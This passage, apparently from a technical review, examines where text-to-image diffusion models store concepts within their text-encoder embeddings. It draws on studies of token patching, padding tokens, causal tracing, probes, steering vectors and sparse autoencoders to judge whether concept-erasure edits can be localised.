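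They tested four generators. Flux-schnell and Flux-dev rely mainly on T5, SDXL-Turbo uses CLIP, and Sana uses Gemma, a language model from Google. The main results are for Flux-schnell. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, judged whether the pictures showed the item, and three people checked 100 cases. The model's answers matched theirs 92.7% of the time on whether a token's picture showed its own item.

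T5's tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". When Kaplan and colleagues kept only the embedding at "lic", Flux drew a pelican. It did not when they kept only the one at "pe" or "an". The input embedding of "lic" is the same in every word that contains this piece, so the information about the pelican must have come from the neighbouring pieces through self-attention.

In Flux-schnell, 89% of items had at least one token that was sufficient alone, and usually only one or two were. Among items of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens were not sufficient. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough for the whole landmark. For T5, it is hard to predict which token will be sufficient. Tokens spelled more like the full item are somewhat more likely to be (the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.4), but the "T" in "T-shirt" can also stand for the shirt.

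Kaplan and colleagues then removed all the insufficient tokens from a prompt at once. About 98% of the pictures that had been correct stayed correct. Across 339 prompts, the failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%, a net gain of only 12 prompts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the published percentages imply that about 14 failures became successes and only 2 successes became failures. Some of the removed tokens may have been contributing to the failures.

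This experiment is of limited use for erasure because it shows only that the insufficient tokens can be removed while "lic" stays. A developer who wants to erase pelicans needs the reverse test, which clears "lic" and keeps every other token, because "pe" and "an" are each insufficient alone but might be enough together or with a neighbouring word such as "beak".

A token can also fail the test even though its embedding contains the concept. In 88% of cases where an item had no sufficient token, the item was missing even from a picture made with all its tokens. Kaplan and colleagues examined these missing items with Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an embedding into a language model's input and has the model describe it. T5 described 67% of them correctly. For example, it described "tuba" as a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece, although Flux had not drawn one. Patching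 therefore measures what this generator can use, and a different generator might be able to use more of the information in the same vector.

Finding the sufficient tokens by generating an image from each one is slow, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained a single linear layer to predict from a token's embedding whether the token was redundant. It was right 83% of the time. Its precision (90%) and recall (86%) imply that roughly 70% of the test tokens belonged to the class it was detecting, so always guessing that class would have been right about 70% of the time. The embedding therefore gives a modest indication of a token's role.

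### Information that crosses between words

If the token "lic" holds the concept of a pelican, an edit could perhaps leave all the other words alone, but only if their embeddings contain no information about the pelican. To test for this kind of mixing, Kaplan and colleagues made two pictures of each item, one from its embeddings as encoded within the full prompt and one from the item encoded by itself. If another item from the prompt appeared only in the full-prompt picture, they counted this as information flow from that other item into the embeddings used to make the picture.

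The researchers found that information flowed between words in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or about 11%. In "a green dog", by contrast, the embedding at "dog" contains nothing visible about the colour. Information flowed from earlier words to later ones about as often as the reverse, as expected of T5, which has no causal mask. When the researchers excluded pairs that belong together in the picture, such as "old" and "man", the rate fell to 6.5%.

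The 11% is a rough figure, because the judge agreed with people only 81% of the time on this question. It is also a rate per pair, but the 1,699 cases average 1.6 for each of the 1,053 prompts, so editing only the concept's own word will often leave some trace of the concept in another word's embedding.

Information flowing between tokens sometimes changes what a word means, even without any edit, which is called semantic leakage. Given "a pool by a table", Flux draws a billiard table. An image generated from the embedding at "pool" alone also shows a billiard table, so T5 had already encoded the wrong sense before the generator started. With "a pool by a chair", the same token gives a swimming pool. In "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the phrase "bus station" changes the meaning of "zebra" to a pedestrian crossing.

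Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts of this kind, in which a human reader would have no doubt about the sense but the model gets it wrong. In 93% of them, the ambiguous item's embedding gave the wrong sense when encoded in the full prompt and the right one when encoded with only its immediate modifiers. They then put the clean version, such as "standing zebra" encoded alone, into the otherwise unchanged prompt embedding:

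| Generator | Wrong sense, original embedding | After replacing the item's embeddings | With RAG-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux-schnell | 94% | 14% | 43% |
| Flux-dev | 79% | 20% | 39% |

RAG-Diffusion is a rival method that confines each item to its own region of the picture. The researchers picked prompts that fail, so the high starting rates don't measure how common leakage is.

This is some of the best evidence that a local edit can work. Changing a few rows of T5's output changed what Flux drew in most cases, even though the other rows came from a prompt in which the item had the wrong sense. However, the edit replaced the crossing with a zebra. Deleting a concept without replacing it may be harder, because no new concept would compete with whatever remains of the old one in the other rows.

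Semantic leakage also occurs in Google's Nano Banana, a closed model. Because its embeddings can't be accessed, Kaplan and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as bats flying above a baseball stadium (misleading) and above a football stadium (neutral). They counted a case as leakage if only the neutral prompt produced the intended animal. The rate was 26%, rising to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one.

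### T5, CLIP and Gemma

CLIP and Gemma use a causal mask, so the last token of an item is the first that can hold information about the whole item. Kaplan and colleagues found that this token is also usually sufficient to represent the item, as "square" is for "Times Square".

| Encoder and generator | Text a token can draw on | Items with a sufficient token | Usual position of that token |
|---|---|---|---|
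| T5, Flux-schnell | whole prompt | 89% | varies |
| Gemma, Sana | its own and earlier tokens | over 89% | last token of the item |
| CLIP, SDXL-Turbo | its own and earlier tokens | 45% | last token of the item |

Gemma splits fewer words because it has a larger vocabulary. In Sana, 17% of item pairs show information flow, and only from earlier items to later ones. For example, in "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", "black baseball" affects "hat" and "flame" affects "decal".

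CLIP stands out because more than half of its items lack a sufficient token, and most of the single-token pictures are abstract or unrelated to the item. But pictures made from its end-of-text token alone matched the whole prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full embedding. CLIP's causal mask can't fully explain this, because Gemma also has one and shows no such effect. A more likely explanation is CLIP's training, which compared images with only the end-of-text embedding.

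Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the low figure for CLIP's words may partly be an artefact of patching. Isolating "cat" also replaces the end-of-text embedding with one from an empty prompt. That embedding normally gives the generator a summary of the prompt, so the empty version may outweigh the information in the embedding of "cat".

Toker and colleagues tested the end-of-text token with a different measure, the CLIP score. In SDXL, images generated from this token alone scored 0.30, compared with 0.34 for the full embedding. In Stable Diffusion 2, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33. CLIP also computes this score from an end-of-text embedding, so the score may miss whatever that embedding leaves out.

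### When padding carries meaning

One might expect padding to be empty. Toker and colleagues tested this in six models with 500 new prompts, drawing ten pictures per prompt for each condition. In one condition they replaced only the padding with clean padding. In the other they kept the padding and replaced the rest. They compared the results with pictures from the full embedding by KID, a relative of FID for which lower also means more similar. They published KID values for five of the models:

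| Model | Text encoder while the generator trained | Only the padding replaced | Only the padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Flux-schnell | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted | 7.37 | 0.48 |

With a frozen encoder, replacing the padding changed almost nothing, and the padding alone gave pictures unlike the originals. SDXL, the sixth model, behaved the same way. In the two models whose encoders were trained along with the generator, the padding carried useful information. In LLaMA-UNet, which combines Meta's LLaMA with a U-Net, it was a better source than the words. Most of the information was in the padding closest to the prompt. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. When Toker and colleagues gradually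 undid LLaMA's adaptation to image generation, fewer padding tokens carried information, which suggests that the training put it there.

In Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, joint attention lets the text vectors change inside the generator. For Flux, Toker and colleagues therefore repeated the replacement before every attention block at every denoising step. Images generated from the padding alone then had a CLIP score of 0.22, halfway between 0.10 for clean padding and 0.33 for the full prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding supplied the cosy look but not the rest of the scene.

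Flux's padding thus starts out nearly empty and fills up during generation. This should be fairly harmless for an edit made before the generator starts, since the padding can only pick up what the other text vectors and the picture provide. When the encoder itself fills the padding, as in LLaMA-UNet, the padding also holds the concept, so an edit has to change it too.

### Seventy copies of a summary

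Several experiments found substantial information in the padding of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, although these versions also use a frozen encoder and by this account their padding should be nearly empty. The likely reason is the choice of padding token. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these versions fill the unused positions with more end-of-text tokens instead of a separate padding token. "A cat in Van Gogh style" therefore has 70 end-of-text embeddings, at positions 7 to 76. *Padding Tone* treats the end-of-text token separately from the padding and doesn't name the padding token of Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL, so its result for those models doesn't carry over to versions 1.4 and 1.5.

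It makes sense that these copies would contain information about the prompt. The encoder has learned to turn their shared input embedding into a summary of the prompt, and each copy can draw on the same words. The copies differ only in their position vectors and in which earlier copies they can draw on. The encoder would not have learned to summarize the prompt in an arbitrary filler character.

In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) found that most of the end-of-text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lie very close to one another. When they compressed the whole block of these embeddings to a matrix with an average rank of about 8, meaning that all its rows are combinations of about eight independent vectors, the results across 100 pictures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When they overwrote every word's embedding with a copy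 of one end-of-text embedding, the picture still showed similar content. The end-of-text embeddings are not quite identical, however. STEDiff found that they become less similar to the first one the further they are from it, and that this happens faster for complex prompts.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested how much the generator relies on this block. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they overwrote either the words' embeddings or all the end-of-text embeddings with zeros or random noise. They scored the pictures with BLIP-VQA, a network that answers questions such as "a blue bird?" and reports its probability of "yes":

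| Words | End-of-text tokens | BLIP-VQA score |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0.90 |
| noise | intact | 0.77 |
| zeros | intact | 0.75 |
| intact | zeros | 0.54 |
| intact | noise | 0.36 |

Keeping only the end-of-text embeddings gave better results than keeping only the words. In the last two rows, the same words scored 0.54 with zeros as filler and 0.36 with noise, so the score does not measure how much information the words contain.

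In a second experiment, Yi and colleagues swapped the end-of-text embeddings within 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The resulting pictures matched the prompt that supplied the end-of-text embeddings (BLIP-VQA score 0.44) better than the prompt that supplied the words (0.33). Objects and their shapes mostly came from the end-of-text embeddings, while colours and textures often came from the words. The swap took effect in the first few denoising steps, when the generator sets the overall shapes.

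End-of-text tokens dominate partly because there are so many of them. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt, leaving fewer positions for end-of-text tokens, the images moved back towards the words. The content of these tokens enters the image mainly through the cross-attention values. Swapping the end-of-text embeddings between two prompts only when computing the keys left the original prompt well ahead, at 0.71 against 0.24, while swapping them only in the values brought the two prompts nearly level, at 0.37 and 0.40.

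### Why studies disagree about words and padding

Yu and colleagues masked parts of Stable Diffusion's prompt embedding and found that the words matter more than the padding, which seems to contradict Yi and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues compared equal numbers of word and padding positions, while Yi and colleagues replaced the whole block of padding. If the padding holds 70 near-copies of a summary, masking five of them leaves 65, and the picture will hardly change. Both results are to be expected if the copies are redundant.

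A second disagreement is harder to settle. Yu and colleagues report that replacing one word's embedding, such as "dog" with "cat", changes the animal and keeps the background, although the padding still describes a dog. The results of Yi and colleagues suggest that the padding should often determine the animal instead. However, Yu and colleagues rely on a small number of example pictures, and an average of 0.44 against 0.33 is compatible with the words prevailing in many prompts. Yu and colleagues also claim that the words carry content and the padding carries style, which fits poorly with the finding that end-of-text embeddings determine objects. If their claim holds for painters, though, editing only an artist's name would leave the style information in the padding, the more important place to edit, unchanged.

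Li and colleagues tested which embeddings must be cleared to erase a concept. Stable Diffusion 1.4 handles "without" badly and usually draws glasses when given the prompt "a man without glasses". When they set the embedding at "glasses" to zero, the man still wore glasses. The same happened when they left that embedding intact and set all the end-of-text embeddings to zero. The glasses disappeared only when they set both to zero.

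So in that prompt, either the word's embedding or the end-of-text block can supply the glasses on its own. If an experiment keeps only one of them, the glasses will still appear, which may wrongly suggest that editing that one would be enough to remove them. Farashah and colleagues likewise had to align more than the tokens that name nudity.

In one image from *Multi-Concept T2I-Zero* (Tunanyan, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the region showing a pot attends only weakly to the token "pot" and draws on the padding tokens instead. Editing the "pot" token alone would probably leave the pot in the image.

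The copies summarise the whole prompt, so clearing them can affect more than the target concept. When Li and colleagues set both "glasses" and the end-of-text block to zero, other parts of the picture often changed too. The summary also mixes things together when a prompt names several of them. *Magnet* (2024) attributes two familiar faults to this mixing in the padding embeddings: one object takes on another's colour, or an object vanishes, as when a sheep is replaced by the car in the same prompt. Tunanyan and colleagues found that padding embeddings often lie closer to one of two named objects than to the other, so the same edit could affect the two objects differently.

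In "a cat in Van Gogh style", all 70 end-of-text embeddings contain information about both the cat and the painter. Replacing them with clean embeddings would remove much of the information about both. To erase only the painter, an edit has to change part of each embedding and leave the part that describes the cat.

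## Which layers of the encoder hold a concept

The 70 end-of-text embeddings of "a cat in Van Gogh style" all start from the same input embedding, which contains nothing about painters. Information about Van Gogh reaches them through self-attention over twelve layers. An edit inside the encoder might remove this information before it spreads, so there would be no need to separate it from information about the cat in all 70 embeddings. This requires a layer where the information about Van Gogh is still in one place.

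### Damaging a prompt and repairing one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for such a layer with causal tracing, a technique that earlier researchers had used to find where language models store facts. Each of the encoder's twelve layers has a self-attention part and a feed-forward part, so there are 24 parts to test. For the Van Gogh prompt, the procedure goes like this:

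1. Encode the prompt normally and record what each part adds to each row.
2. Encode it again with random noise added to the input embeddings of "van" and "gogh". The generator no longer draws the style.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite one part's output at one position with the recorded output. Everything after that part runs as usual.
4. Generate a picture and check whether the style has returned.

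The size of the recovery is the indirect effect of the repaired part $\ell$:

$$\text{IE}_\ell = \bigl|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_\ell^{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\bigr|$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $c$ is the caption. The corrupted picture is the same whichever part is repaired, so Basu and colleagues compared only the scores of the restored pictures. To decide what counts as a recovery, they had people judge the pictures for ten prompts per attribute. They used the lowest average score among the repairs that people accepted as the cut-off for a larger set of 560 captions about styles, 560 about colours, 168 about objects and 56 about animals doing something. They left out viewpoints and numbers of objects because Stable Diffusion often gets those wrong even with an uncorrupted prompt.

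In the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, only one of the 24 parts restored the attribute. For all four attributes, this was the first layer's self-attention at the last token of the subject ("gogh" in this prompt). In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers could restore an attribute, and the set varied by attribute. The U-Net's first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions.

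The location in the encoder makes sense because the causal mask makes "gogh" the first position that can hold the whole name, and the first layer's self-attention is the first step that combines its two halves. But the test also favours early layers. A repair in the first layer leaves eleven more layers to build on the name and copy it into the end-of-text rows. A repair at "gogh" in the tenth layer probably comes too late for most of that copying, even if that layer normally carries much information about the painter.

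The tracing result therefore means that a clean output from the first layer is enough to recover the concept. The later layers must also carry the concept, because the generator receives only the last layer's output.

### Encoders without a single entry point

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on more models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* and concluded that a single causal state appears only when a CLIP encoder works alone. They found one in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which each have one CLIP encoder, but none in SDXL, which has two encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

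The reason it disappears is less clear. With T5, repairing one token may not be enough, because later words can also hold the subject. In SDXL, repairing one encoder may leave the other encoder's part of the matrix damaged.

The follow-up also revised the findings about the generator. In a test called LocoGen, Basu and colleagues gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the embedding of a prompt for just "a painting", while all the other layers received the embedding of a prompt that named the artist. Changing the input of two adjacent layers was enough to remove the style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while SDXL required changing three of 70. Five people compared pictures made with and without the swap and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of cases. DeepFloyd was again the exception, because the relevant layers varied with the prompt. They started at layer 6 for "the British Monarch"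 and at layer 12 for "the President of the United States".

LocoGen's result is compatible with the 2023 tracing, which found that most cross-attention layers were not causal, because the two methods test different things. Tracing repairs one layer of a damaged run, so it finds layers that are sufficient on their own. LocoGen withholds the style from a few layers of an intact run, so it finds layers that are necessary. Two adjacent layers can be necessary for a style even if neither can restore it alone. Tracing tested only sufficiency in the encoder too, so encoder layers it did not identify may still be necessary.

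### Pictures from unfinished embeddings

Tracing also reveals little about what the encoder has worked out by a given layer. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, studied this by stopping the encoder early. They took the matrix $W_\ell$ as it stood after layer $\ell$, padding included, applied the rescaling that normally comes only after the last layer, and passed the result to the generator $G$:

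$$I_\ell = G\bigl(\text{LN}(W_\ell)\bigr)$$

The generator does not produce coherent pictures without the rescaling, $\text{LN}$. Toker and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, generating pictures from every fourth encoder layer with four starting noises. Ten people and GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, answered about 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether a certain object appeared.

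In DeepFloyd, whose encoder has about twice as many layers as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the right picture emerged later for more complicated prompts:

| Prompt | Example | Layers at which the right picture emerged |
|---|---|---|
| One object | "a cow" | 4–16 |
| An object and its colour | "a yellow dolphin" | 16–20 |
| Two objects, each with a colour | "a pink snail and an orange donut" | 20–24 |

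Before that, the pictures often showed the right things in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting. Only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues call the early state a "bag of concepts", in which the parts are present but not yet properly connected.

How early a concept appears also depends on how common it is. Kangaroos and other familiar animals appeared as early as layer 8, while unfamiliar ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. Toker and colleagues used visits to an animal's Wikipedia page as a proxy for its frequency in the training data. For celebrities, a human figure appeared first and a recognisable face only in the final layers. An edit to the encoder's middle layers could therefore act on a complete representation of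 a kangaroo but only a partial one of a celebrity.

CLIP and T5 seem to retrieve such knowledge differently. In T5, an unfamiliar animal first appeared as some animal, then as a mammal, then as the right species. CLIP's first meaningful picture already resembled the final animal. However, this contrast comes only from examples, and the measured curves for the two encoders looked alike.

A blank or muddled picture from an early layer is as hard to interpret as a failed patching test, because the concept may be present in a form the generator can't use. *Diffusion Lens* also reports its main results for prompts that the complete model drew correctly. When the model failed on prompts with one coloured object or two objects in some relation, an earlier layer had given a correct picture in about 80% of cases, so the encoder had evidently represented the scene properly before later layers spoiled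 it.

### Where a concept enters and where it takes shape

Toker and colleagues regard gradual retrieval as evidence against the view that knowledge sits in particular layers. Yet the single causal state and the gradual build-up both occur in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so they can't be incompatible. The explanation lies in how a transformer computes a row. Every layer adds something and removes nothing outright, so after layer $\ell$ the row at position $i$ is a running total:

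$$\text{row}_i^{(\ell)} = x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \bigl(s_i^{(k)} + f_i^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input embedding with its position vector, $s_i^{(k)}$ is what self-attention adds in layer $k$, and $f_i^{(k)}$ is what the feed-forward network adds. Diffusion Lens generates an image from the full sum, while causal tracing restores a single term. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025), a paper on image encoders, also notes that Diffusion Lens does not separate the contributions of the individual parts.

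The tracing results confirm this reading. The feed-forward network treats each position separately, so restoring the whole row at "gogh" just before the network would have had exactly the same effect as restoring it just after. If Basu and colleagues had restored the whole row instead of one term, the first feed-forward part would therefore have counted as causal too, but it did not.

In the Van Gogh prompt, $s^{(1)}$ at "gogh" probably identifies the painter, and later terms turn that identity into something the generator can draw as brushwork. The later layers can do this if the first term is intact, but a single intact later term only adds one correct piece to a damaged representation of the name. An image generated straight after the first layer would still be unlikely to look like a Van Gogh, because most of the processing happens in later layers.

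This account predicts a trade-off for editing. A concept occupies one position at the encoder's input, before the encoder has computed the meaning of the whole prompt. By the output, that meaning is complete but spread over dozens of rows.

### A classifier at every layer

Diffusion Lens can find only what the generator is able to draw. A probe, which is a classifier trained on a network's internal vectors, avoids this restriction. Farashah and colleagues trained one at each layer of the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They averaged a prompt's rows, leaving out the padding, and trained a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from their anchors. They repeated this for ten random splits into training and test halves and converted the test error $\varepsilon$ into the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance:

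$$\text{PAD} = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

If the classifier mislabels 10% of the test prompts, the distance is $2(1 - 0.2) = 1.6$. Perfect separation gives 2, and guessing, which is wrong half the time, gives 0.

The formula estimates the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence in their bound on the concept risk, restricted to linear classifiers. If the classifier returns "yes" for a share $p$ of the concept prompts and a share $q$ of the anchors, and the two groups are the same size, its error is $(1 - p + q)/2$. The formula then gives $2(p - q)$, twice the difference between the "yes" rates.

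The two groups were separable at every layer of the original encoder. After TEA retrained the encoder, they were less separable at every layer, especially the last few. DES, a rival method that also retrains the encoder, reduced separability less. As a control, Farashah and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to separate concept prompts from unrelated COCO captions. The distance between these two groups was close to 2 both before and after the edit, so TEA had not simply made all prompts look alike.

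Separation at every layer of the original encoder does not establish that every layer holds the concept of nudity. One of the anchors replaces "a topless woman" with "a woman in summer dress". These prompts contain different words, so even an average of the input embeddings before the first layer would help tell them apart. The probe could be detecting vocabulary at the early layers and nudity at the late ones, and the distance would look the same.

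The control has a weakness too. It rules out a general collapse of the encoder, but it can miss damage to ordinary prompts. PAD can't exceed 2, and it stays near 2 as long as two groups of embeddings are perfectly separable, even if they move much closer together. The embeddings of COCO captions could therefore shift enough to visibly change the pictures while the control still showed a value near 2.

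A probe can show that information is present, but the generator may not use it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator does not receive the outputs of layers 1 to 11, so what a classifier finds there matters only if it survives to the encoder's final output. The probe may also miss information that the generator does use, because it leaves out the padding, which strongly influences the picture in this model. Toker and colleagues add that probes can memorise their training examples, though testing on held-out prompts, as Farashah and colleagues did, reduces that risk.

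### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing a fact to a layer does not show which layer to edit, at least in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They traced 652 facts that the model knew through its feed-forward layers. They then planted false facts, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, at various layers using ROME, a method that rewrites one weight matrix.

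The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well editing the fact there worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, along with three other variants and three other editing methods, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

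Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Tracing finds where the model carries a fact, but editing elsewhere may change the fact just as well. They still credit tracing with identifying the right token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

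CLIP may be a more favourable case. In 2023, Basu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Diff-QuickFix, their method for rewriting the output matrix of one self-attention layer. The edit removed styles and objects only when they applied it to the first layer, which was the one tracing had picked. When they edited any of the other eleven layers, the pictures still matched the concept they had tried to erase. In GPT-J, by contrast, editing almost any layer worked.

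The agreement between tracing and editing covers a narrow case. All four attributes traced to the same layer, so the results can't show whether tracing differences between concepts predict edit success, which Hase and colleagues tested with 652 facts. The comparison also used only one type of edit, applied to one matrix at a time. The first layer adds the painter's name to the row before the second layer runs, and changing what a single later layer adds leaves the name in place. A method that changes several layers together might succeed without changing the first.

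An edit can also remove a concept but be made in a poorly chosen layer. When Lee and colleagues used Diff-QuickFix against nudity, its rate on a subset of I2P fell from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on COCO captions also fell, by 0.037. They attribute this drop to the early layers, whose features many concepts share. Their own method, HiRM, changes weights only in the first layer but chooses the changes by their effect on the last layer's output. This fits the trade-off between entry and exit, although nudity is only one concept and perhaps an unusually diffuse one.

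Editing the right layers can still work poorly if the edit targets the wrong tokens, as DeepFloyd shows. LocoGen found layers in DeepFloyd's generator that controlled an attribute, but editing the weights there worked poorly. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, T5, because their edit remapped only the last token of the subject and T5 also places information about the subject in the tokens after it.

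A similar gap appears in CLIP when a prompt evokes a concept without naming it. Tracing starts by corrupting the tokens of a painter's name, so it can locate the painter only in prompts that contain the name. After Basu and colleagues erased Van Gogh at the traced layer, the edit worked on most paraphrases and misspellings, but the prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no token with his name, still produced his style.

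## Which directions in the embedding hold a concept

If all prompts that evoke Van Gogh, such as "Starry Night painting", share a direction, an edit along that direction could work whatever words the user picks. Researchers look for such directions by comparing the embeddings of contrasting prompts, or by training sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an embedding into many simple parts. They then shift embeddings along the direction and see what changes in the picture.

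### Steering vectors

A steering vector makes a concept stronger or weaker when added to a network's internal vectors. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) make such vectors for image generators without training any network. They have a language model write 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a portrait of a happy person and one of a sad person. From each prompt, they keep only the final embeddings of the word that expresses the concept, averaging them if the word has several tokens. As is usual for concept directions, they subtract the average over the "sad" prompts from the average over the "happy" prompts to get a vector $s$. They then scale $s$ to length one to get the steering vector $d$.

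To edit a prompt, they add $\alpha d$ to the embeddings of a few chosen tokens. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Bias in the prompt pairs carries over to the vector. For example, if the young people in the prompts are mostly women and the old ones mostly men, the vector for age also changes gender. Keeping only the embeddings of "young" and "old" doesn't fully solve this, because self-attention has already mixed the rest of the prompt into them. Ekin and Gandelsman therefore also tell the language model to use neutral nouns such as "person".

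A second, smaller language model selects which tokens of the user's prompt to edit. If the prompt already mentions the attribute, the model selects that word. For example, to add a smile to "a sad man", it selects "sad". Otherwise it selects the noun, "man". The edit then adds a vector derived from words like "happy" to the embedding of "man", and the man in the picture smiles.

This is a little surprising, because Kaplan and colleagues found no visible sign of the colour in the embedding at "dog" in "a green dog". The generator can evidently use an attribute in a row where the encoder may not have put it. Steering therefore shows which changes the generator responds to, but it is only indirect evidence of where an ordinary prompt's embedding holds the concept.

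### How far to push

A weak push changes nothing and a strong one spoils the picture, so Ekin and Gandelsman search for the usable range separately for each prompt:

1. Take the largest inner product between $s$ and the embeddings of the "positive" prompts as a first guess at the maximum strength. Double it, up to three times, as long as the picture stays reasonably close to the original.
2. Generate pictures at four evenly spaced strengths and measure how different neighbouring pictures look with DreamSim, a perceptual distance for which lower means more alike.
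3. Insert a new strength where the picture changes too abruptly, up to a total of ten, and shift the others until the changes are about even.
4. Keep only the strengths whose pictures lie within a set distance of the unedited one. The limits are 0.05 to 0.15 for a local edit such as a smile, and 0.15 to 0.30 for a change of style or of the whole scene.

The search takes about 14 pictures and 26 seconds per prompt. Ekin and Gandelsman tested the method on 198 prompts, with edits such as smiles, rust, winter and cartoon style. They measured success by how much the edit raised a vision-language model's score for the requested change. In Flux, the choice of tokens made a large difference:

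| Tokens edited | Gain in edit score | DreamSim distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Tokens chosen by the language model | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| All tokens | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Editing only the chosen tokens gave 86% of the effect of editing them all, while changing the picture 59% as much. Flux Slider, which trains a small add-on to the generator for each concept, did slightly worse on both measures, with 0.36 for effect and 0.23 for change to the picture.

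The DreamSim distances are a limited measure of preservation because they also include the change the user asked for, such as turning a summer scene into winter. The search also limits the distance in advance. The average was 0.16 for local edits and 0.32 for changes to the whole scene, close to the upper limits of 0.15 and 0.30. For local edits in Flux, the edit strength also rises gradually over the denoising steps, so the layout has largely settled before the edit takes full effect. A well-preserved background is therefore weak evidence that the vector contains only the smile.

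### What a sparse autoencoder does

Comparing prompts requires someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring directions in a large collection of embeddings, without labels. It has an encoder that turns an embedding $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds the embedding from that list. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, use a version that allows only $k$ entries of $z$, its units, to be active at once:

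$$z = \text{Top-}k\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Top-$k$ then keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the bias vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Some units tend to stop activating permanently during training. A second, smaller loss reactivates them by training the least active units to reconstruct whatever the first reconstruction missed.

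Each unit has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in embedding space. With $k = 32$, the decoder builds every embedding from the fixed vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ and at most 32 of these directions. If "cat" and "watercolour" appear in many different combinations, the autoencoder can rebuild all the combinations with one direction for each concept, while a separate direction for every pair would soon use up the units. Single units may therefore come to match single concepts, but this is only a tendency, since the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and has no term for concepts.

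### SAEdit

Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the final token embeddings of T5. The autoencoder has 65,536 units, about 300 of them active for each token, and its training data came from 12 million prompts, most of them captions of people.

To find the units for laughing, they encode "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and record each unit's highest activation over all the tokens of each prompt. They then divide the second value by the first, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

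$$R_i = \frac{\max_{\text{tokens}} z_i(\text{a woman laughing})}{\max_{\text{tokens}} z_i(\text{a woman}) + \epsilon}$$

Suppose one unit has the value 2 in both prompts, another rises from 0 to 1.5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The first ratio is about 1 and the second is 150, so a threshold keeps only the second unit. Taking the maximum over tokens avoids having to know which token holds the concept, which is hard to predict in T5. Kamenetsky and colleagues repeat this for 100 pairs of prompts and extract the main direction that the results share, $d_{\text{edit}}$. They then edit a single token embedding $e$, such as the one at "woman":

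$$e' = S_{\text{dec}}\bigl(S_{\text{enc}}(e) + \omega\, d_{\text{edit}}\bigr)$$

Here $S_{\text{enc}}$ and $S_{\text{dec}}$ are the two halves of the autoencoder, and $\omega$ is the strength. The decoder is linear, so the formula comes apart into

$$e' = e + \omega\, W_{\text{dec}}\, d_{\text{edit}} - \text{reconstruction error}$$

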